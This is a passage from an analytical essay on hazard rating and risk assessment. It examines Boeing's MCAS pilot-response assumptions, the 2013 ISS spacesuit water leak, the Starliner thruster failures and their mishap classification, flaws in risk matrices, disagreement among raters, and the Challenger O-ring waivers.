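The three-second reaction time goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The JATR found no studies that supported it, but did find a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and how to respond. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so the usual figure needed no evidence.

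Boeing also had to show that pilots could handle an aircraft that was already out of trim. It used 0.6 degrees, which is three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, the rate of the pilots' electric trim with the flaps up. Three seconds at the MCAS rate would have been 0.81 degrees.

### What the simulator pilots did not face

Boeing checked its assumptions in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, and pilots responded to the turning trim wheel, the heavier column and the dropping nose. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the response to the movement, whatever had caused it. The engineers therefore did not simulate a particular cause, such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

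A faulty sensor triggers cockpit warnings as well as MCAS. On the accident flights, the captain's control column began to shake around take-off, which is a warning that the aircraft is about to stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and this triggered further alerts. All of this began before MCAS first moved the stabiliser, so the crews were already dealing with what could have looked like an instrument problem.

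The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response. The JATR found that Boeing had reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about false angle-of-attack readings without formally validating them. On those aircraft, a false reading could not set off MCAS.

An assessor who starts from the possible loss deliberately sets the cause aside, which is sound when the severity rating gives no credit for controls. A stabiliser that keeps pushing the nose down is dangerous whatever the cause. But once the assessor credits a human response, the cause matters because it determines what the person will see, hear and have to do at that moment. Boeing's test omitted the failure mode but still credited the human response.

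The JATR later tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that it did not reproduce the forces on the manual trim wheel. Pilots need this wheel after turning off the electric trim, and it gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster or further out of trim.

### One activation or many

Boeing reasoned that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. That follows if the crew always succeeds, since every activation then starts from the same position.

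It fails if the crew only partly reverses each activation. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots reverse 2. After five rounds the aircraft is 2.5 degrees out of trim, as if the pilots had ignored one activation, and the sixth takes it to 5 degrees. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The pilots countered these movements until the last few, which they did not fully reverse.

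Boeing also took a shortcut when it analysed combinations of failures. The only angle-of-attack case it examined was the worst one, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already considered this case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. The JATR found that this was not enough to identify the dangers of a false reading from a single sensor. That failure is more likely because it takes only one fault, and it happened on both accident flights. The top rating did harm here because it gave the analysts a reason not to look further.

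Boeing also extended MCAS, which it had designed for high speeds, to low speeds during flight testing. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the revised function in a simulator and Boeing kept the same hazard ratings. But the JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software versions that included the low-speed values. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case.

### How the rating allowed a single sensor

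Under the certification rules of the time, a catastrophic failure had to be extremely improbable, and the FAA had advised since 1988 that a failure with a single cause could not generally meet that standard. A catastrophic rating would therefore have made it very hard for Boeing to let one sensor trigger MCAS. A "major" failure only has to be remote, and a single reliable sensor may be enough to meet that requirement.

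Boeing fitted the aircraft with two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS could activate on the reading of either one alone. The JATR noted that MCAS did not compare the sensors and that its authority was not limited enough to keep the effects of a failure in line with the severity rating. In its design instructions, Boeing told engineers to try to remove a hazard, or add protective features or warnings, before relying on pilots.

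Boeing's reasoning was circular, like that of the nuclear assessor who assumes the filters work. Boeing rated the hazard "major" because it assumed pilots would respond quickly, and that rating allowed the design to use a single sensor. When that sensor failed, it set off alerts that made a quick response less likely.

However, the rating may not have been the reason for the design. The JATR reported a perception that Boeing's hazard assessments recorded designs engineers had already chosen. In that case, a catastrophic rating would have helped only if someone had been willing to reconsider the design.

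### Three crews

A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, when the same sensor also read about 20 degrees too high. They countered several activations before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim and landed.

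This is evidence that pilots could save the aircraft, but the NTSB found that none of the three crews, including this one, responded as Boeing had assumed. If the three flights had been picked at random, this would be strong evidence against that assumption, because a response that works for 90 per cent of crews would fail three times in a row only once in 1,000. But investigators studied these flights because two aircraft had crashed, and a crew that stopped MCAS at once might never have come to their attention. Nobody can work out from the accidents what share of crews would have coped, but they are enough to reject an assumption that had removed a fatal crash from the rating.

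The FAA's first remedy after the Lion Air accident also relied on pilots. In November 2018 it ordered an expanded runaway-stabiliser procedure, which described the signs of a false sensor reading and required crews to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The data suggest the electric trim was on again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

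The JATR recommended more emphasis on using the electric trim to restore balance before turning it off. A crew that turns the trim off too early is left with the heavy manual wheel. A new procedure is an untested control, even when an agency issues it in response to an accident.

If Boeing had given the pilots no credit as a control, its worksheet would still have listed a fatal crash as an outcome. A rule that counted only verified controls might have let Boeing remove the crash, because it had tested pilots in a simulator and a panel could easily have accepted those tests as proof. Partial credit would have required a failure rate for the pilots. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, which found that nobody had a method for estimating that rate for a particular system.

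An assessor can't ignore pilots' responses, since an aircraft whose pilots never responded would crash after many ordinary faults. The JATR recommended that the FAA examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on crew action, ask whether it could be catastrophic, and then decide whether the design needs more protection. This is a sensible compromise because the FAA can base the redundancy it requires on what would happen if the crew did not respond, without claiming that they never will.

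We can't tell from the accidents how much difference a better rating alone would have made. The final operating manual omitted the draft's description of MCAS, so pilots were unlikely to know about the function. Boeing had also scattered the technical description of MCAS across several documents, and the JATR thought fuller FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

### Rules and guidance since 2024

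In September 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure whenever they assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked for better ways to test such assumptions, and for design standards for systems that help pilots see what to do first.

Five years later, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the certification rules for large aircraft. A catastrophic failure must now be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. Hazardous failures must be extremely remote, and major failures must be remote. When a system becomes unsafe, the aircraft must give the crew the information they need to correct the problem "in a timely manner". The FAA added those words at the request of Boeing and the Brazilian and Canadian regulators.

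The ban on single failures would have excluded the original MCAS design only if Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic. An assessor who assumes that pilots will respond quickly, and therefore rates the failure "major", can still avoid the ban, so the evidence for that assumption matters just as much with the ban in place.

The FAA lists the NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, none of which dates from 2019. In one, made after the Boeing 787 battery fires, the NTSB asked the FAA to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions about new technology and allow a margin for error. The FAA responded in *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory document with sections on justifying assumptions and on flight crew action. Manufacturers can follow such advice or show in another way that they comply.

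The new rule applies to new designs and to significant changes to existing ones. A manufacturer making a smaller change can still follow the older rules if the FAA originally certified the aircraft under them. This gap matters for aircraft like the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified as a version of a 1967 design. Boeing kept the previous model's angle-of-attack sensors but changed what a false reading could do.

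Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2023) set out a one-year interim policy under that law on what manufacturers must tell the agency. The policy addresses a different weakness, which is that FAA engineers can't question assumptions they don't know about.

Manufacturers have done some of the work on human responses themselves. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association reviewed the recommendations that followed the accidents, including those on pilot response times (GAMA, 2023). Its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page lists two later guides. The December 2024 guide gives a method for predicting crew errors and rating their severity. The December 2025 guide explains how to choose representative pilots for certification tests, which should help with the problem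 of test pilots who know what is coming.

Progress on alerts has been slower. In REDAC (2024), the committee that advises the FAA on research repeated its call for a high-priority project on how alerting systems should direct a crew's attention after a failure. It expected the work to take several years and urged that the project begin as soon as possible.

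## What counts as credible when nothing like it is on record

Boeing's assessors left a fatal crash out of their rating because they trusted pilots to prevent it. Panels also leave out bad outcomes simply because nobody has seen one happen. When a method is based on the worst credible outcome, someone has to decide what is credible. Most people do this by thinking of past cases, but a new failure has none.

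### The FAA's test

Panels need a limit on which outcomes they consider. A car that rolls off a steep driveway could hit a passing petrol tanker and burn down the street, and a panel that assumed such a chain of events for every hazard would rate them all alike. The FAA therefore tells air traffic panels to treat an outcome as credible if it is reasonable to expect it within a system life of 30 years, under the conditions the panel has specified and with the existing controls. The FAA does not count an outcome as credible if its probability is below 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. It also warns panels not to assume that something will not happen just because it has not happened yet.

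The 30-year test corresponds to a much higher probability than the cut-off. Suppose a control centre handles two million operations a year, or 60 million in 30 years. An outcome expected once in that time has a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per operation, more than a million times the cut-off. Most of the outcomes that a panel would argue about fall between the two, where its only guidance is the phrase "reasonable to expect".

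A clean record is weak evidence that an outcome is rare unless the record is long. To be 95 per cent confident that an outcome happens less than once every 30 years on average, a panel would need about 90 years without it. Thirty identical systems could provide 90 years of combined operation in three years, but only if they all ran in similar conditions.

No operating record could show that an outcome's likelihood is below the cut-off, because the control centre would have to run for about 150 million years without the outcome occurring. A panel can reach that conclusion only by calculation, multiplying the failure rates of several barriers, and the calculated likelihood will be far too low if some of those failures share a cause.

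A record's contents also depend on what people chose to count. The FAA concedes that its air traffic organisation historically looked for risk by checking whether an operation had complied with the rules or kept aircraft far enough apart. Some operations that complied still added risk, and a count of rule breaches would not have included them.

### How an empty record stays empty

The FAA's warning about things that have not happened yet is sound, but other parts of its procedure work against it. A panel has to explain in writing how an outcome could occur. If nobody knows the failure mode, nobody can write a good explanation, and the panel is likely to leave the outcome off the worksheet.

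Once a panel drops an outcome from the worksheet as not credible, nobody designs a control or sets a monitoring target for it, or trains staff to recognise it. When a mild instance turns up, people who have never heard of the dangerous version attribute it to something familiar. The record stays empty, and the next panel takes this as further evidence that the outcome is not credible.

NASA's spacesuit teams had worked themselves into this position by the summer of 2013.

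### Water in a helmet

On 16 July 2013, the European astronaut Luca Parmitano was about 44 minutes into a spacewalk outside the International Space Station when he reported water on the back of his head (Hansen, 2019, *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned*). Hansen chaired the mishap board that wrote NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013).

The board estimated that 1 to 1.5 litres of water entered the helmet. It spread over Parmitano's ears, eyes and nose, so that he had trouble seeing and breathing, and some of his radio calls stopped getting through. He found his way back to the airlock by feeling along his safety tether's cable. Mission control had called off the spacewalk 23 minutes after the first mention of water.

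Water had got into the same suit a week earlier, at the end of Parmitano's first spacewalk. He assumed the droplets were a normal part of repressurising the airlock that nobody had told him about. When his crewmate took the helmet off, he saw what he considered a lot of water, later estimated at between half a litre and a litre. Parmitano had noticed some water escaping from the valve of his drink bag and thought his chin might have pressed on it. The crew and the ground team blamed the leak mainly on the bag and partly on sweat.

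The bag held about a litre, so it would have had to lose at least half its contents. Some people on the ground thought Parmitano had told them "I didn't drink at all", and others heard "I didn't drink it all". The first version made a leak that large easier to believe. Nobody challenged the explanation, because the spacewalk community believed that drink bags leaked. The board could not find a clear reason for this belief.

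The same explanation, that the water came from the drink bag, delayed the response on the second spacewalk. Parmitano first said he didn't think the bag was the source. Five minutes later, after the team questioned him, he said it might be. Five minutes after that, he said firmly that it was not. Three minutes later, the flight director said it sounded as if the water had come from the bag.

Blaming the bag also made the danger seem limited. The bag held a litre, so it could leak no more than that, and Parmitano drank what was left in it. But the water was coming from the life-support backpack, which held more than four litres.

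### Fogging

NASA's analysts had partly foreseen the failure. Their list of the suit's failure modes included eight ways for water from the backpack to get into the ventilation loop, which blows air into the helmet. One entry gave the quantity as up to 10 pounds (about 4.5 litres) and the consequence as "potential helmet fogging". The hazard report on water in the helmet, titled "Contamination Control. Loss of Visibility", rated the hazard as critical and did not mention asphyxiation.

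The record therefore included the failure mode but not the fatal outcome. The board thought this might be because of ground tests in which a large amount of water in the ventilation loop stalled the fan. People seem to have concluded that a big leak would stop the airflow and fog the visor before much water reached the helmet. Engineers now think that in orbit the water clung to the walls of the fan housing and passed straight through.

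They had also expected any water that got through to streak over the top of the helmet and down the visor. Instead, surface tension held it at the air outlet until it touched the back of Parmitano's head, then carried it round to his face.

The stalling fan was in effect an unlisted control. The board said that if analysts had relied on it, they should have written the assumption down. If the assumption had been on a worksheet, someone might have asked whether the fan would also stall in weightlessness.

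Years of harmless leaks made the danger harder to see. Ground teams knew that small amounts of water could fog the visor or carry its anti-fog soap into an astronaut's eyes, but they came to accept this as normal. In August 2010, a suit they called the "wet" one had a golf-ball-sized amount of water in its helmet and a failed carbon dioxide sensor. In Parmitano's suit, the same kind of sensor failed about six minutes before he first mentioned water. Moisture often made these sensors fail near the end of a long spacewalk, so the early failure did not alarm anyone.

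Analysts had last revised the whole failure list after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and budget cuts in 2013 stopped an effort to update it. Trainers drew on the list and the hazard reports, so crews and controllers did not learn about the fatal version of the leak. The astronauts' checklist had an entry for excessive water in the helmet, with an instruction to contact mission control, but mission control had no rule for large amounts of water.

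The board traced the immediate fault to debris blocking holes in the suit's water separator. It also found staff had been reluctant to start a formal anomaly report after the first leak because they expected a long process and wanted to protect the crew's time. It recommended that the hazard reports list asphyxiation as a catastrophic outcome, that NASA investigate every instance of free water in a suit, and that engineers, safety staff and others review the complete failure list every two years.

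### Five failed thrusters

A better record may not be enough on its own. The failure on Boeing's Starliner had already happened on two earlier flights, but nobody had fully explained it.

Starliner left for the space station on 5 June 2024 on its first crewed test, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. According to NASA's investigation report, extracted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), five thrusters failed on the approach. Starliner could no longer make every movement and rotation it needed (a loss of six-degree-of-freedom control). It could not move forward, and its control of pitch and yaw was weaker. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters and the spacecraft docked.

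Thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that the thrusters might face temperatures outside their qualified range. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving this problem, and the investigators wrote that in doing so it had mischaracterised how severe the thermal risks were. According to Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, the earlier inquiries had often stopped short of the direct cause, applied a fix or accepted an "unexplained anomaly".

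The spacecraft's survival on the two earlier flights was very weak evidence that it would survive another such failure, though managers could easily have taken some comfort from it. Even on the generous assumption that both flights tested the same thing, the formula for a run of clean tests gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 78 per cent on the chance that the next such failure ends in disaster.

NASA and Boeing then spent the summer firing the thrusters in orbit and testing others on the ground, as Aerospace America reported, while engineers argued about whether Wilmore and Williams could come home in the spacecraft. NASA and Boeing assessed risk differently. Some people told the investigators that NASA seemed to have to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. If nobody knows why a thruster fails, neither side can prove its case, so the decision goes against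 whichever side has the burden of proof.

Technical teams complained that they had too little time to study the data and work out explanations. Some interviewees thought managers and Boeing presented the data too optimistically, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Scientific American reported that staff outside Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which ran the mission, felt particularly excluded.

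NASA eventually chose the cautious option, landing Starliner empty in September 2024 and bringing the astronauts back in a SpaceX capsule the following March. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, this time in the crew module, leaving only one that could control rotation about one axis. The investigators concluded that losing that thruster too would have killed any crew on board.

### A mishap, twenty months later

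NASA's most serious category is the Type A mishap. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap* explains that the category covers direct costs of at least $2 million, the loss of a crewed aircraft or spacecraft, and an unexpected departure from controlled flight, with some exceptions. NASA did not declare one while Starliner was in orbit. Isaacman later attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Wattles reported in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* that NASA at first let the Commercial Crew Program investigate itself.

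NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025, eight months after the launch. After the helmet leak, it had taken six days to appoint an investigation board.

NASA formally labelled the leak a "high visibility close call" from the start, and gave the same label to Starliner's first uncrewed flight. The Starliner flight that carried two astronauts had no mishap label. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, argued that declaring a mishap or close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew would return.

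On 19 February 2026 NASA classed the flight as Type A, its top mishap classification, citing the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage. Nobody was hurt and the crew regained control before docking, but NASA said the classification reflected the potential for a significant mishap. Isaacman put the cost at 100 times the $2 million threshold, or about $200 million, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). He was careful not to equate the flight with the shuttle disasters, which are also Type A.

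NASA put Starliner's flight in the same mishap category as a recent accident in which a NASA research aircraft landed with its wheels up and nobody was injured. A category this broad is a poor measure of how close Starliner came to killing someone. It is useful in practice because it requires an independent review and puts the event in NASA's mishap records, where people working on other spacecraft can find it. NASA also counted potential harm in its rating, and people who rate AI incidents now disagree about whether to do that.

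Engineers were still looking for the root cause when NASA made the announcement. The agency could rate the event without knowing why the thrusters had failed, because the rating depended on what the spacecraft had done and could have done next.

Accepting a risk in advance can make later events less likely to be classed as mishaps. NASA training slides appear to exclude "test-induced (accepted risk)" from the definition of a mishap, along with normal wear and tear. Excluding accepted test risk makes sense if engineers burst a tank on purpose to see how much pressure it can take. But if NASA had applied the exclusion to Starliner, managers who accepted the thruster risk before launch could have kept the thruster failures out of the mishap records.

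### Three defaults for an unexplained failure

A panel that cannot explain a failure still has to rate its severity. It can assume the worst imaginable outcome until someone shows that the harm has a limit. It can use the rating of the nearest known case. Or it can give a provisional rating, with a list of tests that could change it and a deadline for doing them.

| Default | After the first wet helmet | After Starliner's uncrewed flights | Main weakness |
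|---|---|---|---|
| Worst imaginable until bounded | Catastrophic; nobody uses the suit until engineers find a limit to the leak | Catastrophic; no crew flies until engineers explain the failures | Can stop work over many harmless faults |
| Nearest known case | A leaking drink bag; the next spacewalk goes ahead | A familiar thruster fault; the crew flies | Borrows a limit that may not apply |
| Provisional rating with a deadline | Catastrophic for now; check the bag and run the suit before the next spacewalk | Catastrophic for now; settle the temperature problem before a crew flies | The deadline may slip or lapse |

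Physical quantities often limit the worst imaginable outcome. An analyst who knew nothing about fans or separators could have put drowning on the worksheet just by knowing that the spacesuit's backpack held more than four litres of water and that an astronaut outside the station cannot take off the helmet.

This default can also create danger, which a panel using it has to count. One of the station's four American spacesuits had been out of service since August 2012, and NASA needs working suits for urgent repairs. If every stray droplet grounded a suit, the crew could be left unable to go outside and fix a failing station.

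Judging a new hazard by the nearest known case is quick and probably right most of the time, which is why people trust it. Past cases are good evidence that a failure can recur, but much weaker evidence that it will be as harmless next time. Starliner's thrusters failed in 2019 and 2022, and anyone who took those failures seriously would have expected more in 2024. *NASA*, Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's list of lessons from the spacewalk, therefore goes too far when it advises that past experience "cannot be relied upon to predict future problems".

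Even a panel that is almost sure of a harmless explanation may not be able to ignore the alternative. Suppose the ground team had been 95 per cent sure that the leak came from the drink bag, and thought that a leak from anywhere else had a one in ten chance of killing the astronaut on the next spacewalk. The chance of a death would then have been 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200. On the FAA's scale, that is a catastrophic outcome in the "frequent" band. If the team had been 99 per cent sure, it would still have been just inside that band.

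The provisional rating therefore seems the best of the three when a useful test is available, provided the panel starts from the worst outcome it cannot rule out. The nearest known case is then the first thing to test. The team could have asked Parmitano how much he had drunk, checked what was left in the bag, and run the suit inside the station.

The deadline for the tests should be the next time someone is exposed to the hazard, which for the spacesuit was a week away. A fixed period, such as the FAA's 30 days for assessing an emergency repair, would have been no use here, because the second spacewalk would already have taken place. The panel also has to decide in advance what happens if the tests are late. In that case, the severe rating should stand and the spacewalk should wait for the results.

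Managers will be tempted to accept the quickest explanation, and a launch date that is always close gives them a constant reason to do so. In the five years before Starliner's crewed flight, the launch date slipped so often that the programme spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch.

None of these defaults would have helped controllers decide what to do when the thrusters failed on the approach. Wilmore and Williams were already exposed, and every option was dangerous. The investigators praised the decision to recover the thrusters and dock, because backing away for another attempt or heading straight back to Earth could have made the problems worse. A panel in that position has to compare the options with each other, and rating them all catastrophic doesn't help.

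### How much is hindsight

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Hansen's board concluded, "in hindsight," that the second spacewalk should have waited for a better evaluation of the first leak. It also judged that the ground team had performed admirably given what it knew.

Sorting the evidence by date can help correct for this bias. Before the second spacewalk, people at NASA could have known how much water was in the helmet, how much the drink bag held, what had happened to the "wet" suit in 2010, and that the backpack could discharge 10 pounds of water. They learned only afterwards that the fan would keep running in orbit and that the water would creep round an astronaut's face. It would be unfair to expect the team to have predicted a near-drowning in that form, but it had enough information to doubt that the water came from the drink bag.

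The board also believed that an investigation after the first leak would most likely have uncovered the failure. That deserves some scepticism, since five months after the second spacewalk engineers still did not know where the debris in the separator had come from. But the team only needed to find out that the suit was leaking to postpone the second spacewalk, and when the crew tested the suit afterwards, water appeared in the helmet again.

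The two NASA cases show how ground teams can go wrong when they attribute an odd reading to the nearest known case by default. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody convenes a mishap board when the obvious explanation is correct. Teams may have explained hundreds of odd readings this way and been right about nearly all of them.

With Starliner, the happy ending could bias people towards complacency. The spacecraft docked and later landed in one piece, so the danger can look smaller than it was. "We almost did have a really terrible day," NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, said at the press conference, as quoted in *'We almost did have a really terrible day.'*

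Isaacman thought NASA should have declared the mishap much earlier, according to Live Science's *Bungled Boeing Starliner mission was the highest order of mishap* (2026). He did not work at the agency during the flight, and he had the investigators' findings when he criticised its managers. But his argument about the classification does not depend on those findings, because the loss of control happened before docking and mission control knew about it at the time.

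The thruster that failed on the way home makes the decision to leave the crew on the station look even better, but NASA could not have known about that failure when it made the decision. It knew that five thrusters had already failed and that engineers could not agree on whether the spacecraft was safe, which was reason enough to send it back empty.

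## Whether cautious ratings lead to better decisions, and who decides when a panel is split

NASA could be cautious about Starliner because another spacecraft was able to bring the crew home. Most managers have a list of hazards and too little money to fix them all, so they start with the ones a risk matrix ranks highest. A cautious rating helps them only if the matrix ranks hazards in roughly the right order and someone acts on the result.

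### When a matrix ranks hazards backwards

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rank hazards less accurately than a coin toss. He measured risk as probability multiplied by severity, which gives the average loss. His example is a two-by-two matrix that scores probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each into low and high at 0.5. A hazard that is high on both is rated high risk, one that is low on both is rated low, and the rest are rated medium.

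Suppose the severe hazards are rare and the mild ones common, so that each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. Three such hazards might look like this:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk level on the matrix | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

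The hazard rated low has more than twice the risk of the other two. Across the whole set, every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125, and every hazard rated low has a risk of 0.125 or above. So whenever the matrix gives two of these hazards different ratings, it ranks the less risky one higher, whereas a coin toss would rank them correctly half the time.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) works through another example from Cox, which compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. On the matrix in an older edition of the US military standard, both leaks arguably count as frequent, so the small one is rated a medium risk and the large one a high risk. But the small leak spills about 52 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

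A panel might still be right to fix the large leak first, since 10 pounds of fuel in one puddle can feed a serious fire and an ounce probably can't. In that case, total weight is the wrong measure of harm. Cox's result depends on the assessor wanting to minimise average loss and having a sensible unit for measuring it.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in data from 1987 to 1996 on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because organisations work hardest to make their worst accidents rare.

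The matrix still put the infections in sensible categories. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, higher than that of any infection rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only by generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the theoretical concern was valid but of limited practical scope here. However, the test covered only twelve infections, and the upper part of the matrix was empty because blood services had already reduced the worst risks. The low category also included infections whose risks differed by a factor of 1,000.

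### Why a cautious matrix breaks Cox's rules

Cox's minimum condition for a matrix to avoid the worst mistakes is that every hazard in a red box should have a higher risk than every hazard in a green one. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why this is hard to achieve. On a graph of probability against severity, hazards of equal risk lie along a curve, but the boxes have straight edges, so each box contains a mixture of risks.

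It follows that a red box can't share an edge with a green one. The row for the lowest probability can't contain a red box either, because its probabilities go down to zero, and a severe outcome with almost no chance of happening has almost no average loss. With two further conditions, a three-by-three grid can be coloured in only one way, with green along the bottom row and left-hand column, red in the top right corner, and yellow everywhere else.

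The FAA deliberately breaks Cox's minimum condition by rating a catastrophic outcome as high risk, however unlikely, if a single failure could cause it. By Cox's measure this is a mistake, because an accident with a one in a trillion chance of killing someone has a smaller average loss than many hazards the FAA rates green, or low risk.

For a new system the FAA has the better argument, because nobody can show that the chance is one in a trillion. Cox's condition compares true risks, but a panel has only estimates. Managers should know, however, that a red box of this kind means that the hazard needs a second barrier, and that it may be a poor guide to which hazard will do the most harm.

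### Forty hazards at the top

A tie is less harmful than a reversed ranking. Suppose a cautious panel rates forty hazards catastrophic and, because it has no data, gives them all the same likelihood. The manager can fix only ten. Choosing at random, the manager would fix between one and two of the five worst on average. In a set of hazards like Cox's, a manager who trusted the matrix could miss all five.

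Few managers would really choose at random. They would probably fix the cheapest hazards, or those whose owners complain the most.

Rating only the new hazards cautiously can lead to worse decisions. Suppose records show that a familiar hazard kills someone about once in ten years. A new hazard would in fact kill someone once in 1,000 years, but the panel has no evidence about it, so it puts the hazard in the most frequent band. The manager spends the year's budget on the new hazard and leaves the familiar one in place, although it kills people a hundred times as often.

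The manager could instead spend the first part of the budget learning more about the hazards. If a short series of tests would move thirty of the forty hazards down a band, the tests may be worth more than the first three repairs. Leveson's alternative matrix, which ranks hazards by the strength of the available controls, could also break some ties without requiring failure rates.

### How far trained raters agree

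A manager comparing hazards also needs to know whether another panel would have rated them the same way. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers asked ten accident investigators at a large European airline to assess 12 real events, giving the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level for each. Agreement among the investigators was low to moderate.

They also used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots, and found they could rely on only four as experts. Both groups were small and came from one airline. But the investigators were rating events that had already happened, which should be easier than rating a failure nobody has seen.

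Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of public leisure activities, including travel. They found that different assessors could give the same hazard very different ratings, and that ratings stayed widely scattered even after the assessors had spent a long time thinking and learning. They attributed much of the disagreement to differences in beliefs and outlook. If they are right, more training in using the matrix would help only a little.

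Some of the disagreement comes from the words on the matrix. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, cites research showing that people attach very different meanings to words such as "unlikely". People also tend to treat any probability below about 5 per cent as zero. The FAA's likelihood bands have numerical limits, which should reduce the confusion over words. But four of the five bands lie entirely below 5 per cent, where people have little sense of the difference between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million.

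Two raters who agree that a collision would be fatal can still rate its severity differently if only one of them trusts an alarm to prevent it.

A panel can find out how much its members disagree by having them write down their ratings before anyone speaks. If seven write "major" and three write "catastrophic", the manager should see those numbers as well as the panel's final rating. The three should also say which control they distrust, because someone may be able to test it.

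### Challenger had the right rating

Even a correct rating given years in advance may not prevent an accident. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, traced the history of the joint's rating in its 1986 report.

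Each joint had two rubber O-rings, the second meant to hold the gas if the first failed. In November 1980 the booster's list of critical items put the joint in category 1R, meaning that a complete failure could destroy the shuttle but that the joint had redundant parts. According to the same entry, nobody could verify the redundancy once the pressure in the motor passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum. The pressure made the joint flex, which widened the gap that the second ring had to fill.

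On 17 December 1982, NASA revised its list and moved the joint to category 1, the most severe rating, for parts with no back-up whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. The revised list described a leak past the first ring as a "single failure point". The rating was correct, and NASA had assigned it three years before the accident.

NASA's rules required the shuttle's systems to survive at least one failure. The joint no longer met this requirement, so the programme needed a waiver, which NASA headquarters approved on 28 March 1983. The shuttle flew again a week later, and it completed 19 flights under the waiver before Challenger's last flight.

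The argument for the waiver was that the first ring's record in tests and earlier firings showed it could be relied on by itself. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the shuttle's 24 flights without losing a crew by January 1986 still left a 95 per cent upper bound of about 12 per cent on the chance of losing one on the next flight. Inspectors had also found damaged O-rings after several flights, milder failures that might have warned NASA.

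In July 1985, after the first O-ring in a booster joint failed to seal and hot gas damaged the second, the booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which should have grounded the shuttle until engineers had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. According to the Rogers Commission, the senior officials responsible for the Challenger launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

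Some records also had not been updated to reflect the 1982 change. A problem-tracking system at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center still listed the joint as 1R in March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. People who looked it up there would have thought the second ring was a working back-up.

The severe rating forced the programme to ask for a waiver, but a single approval then covered flight after flight while evidence against the joint accumulated. The joint was one of hundreds of shuttle items with a top rating, and each needed an argument for flying anyway. A manager who routinely signs such arguments may stop finding any of them alarming.

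### When panel members disagree

The FAA describes its panels' decisions as "consensus-driven". Earlier editions of its air traffic manual told panels to try for consensus and, if that failed, to record the dissenters' opinions and send them to the decision-maker with the results. This is better than a vote because the decision-maker can read the minority's reasons, though the decision-maker doesn't have to act on them.

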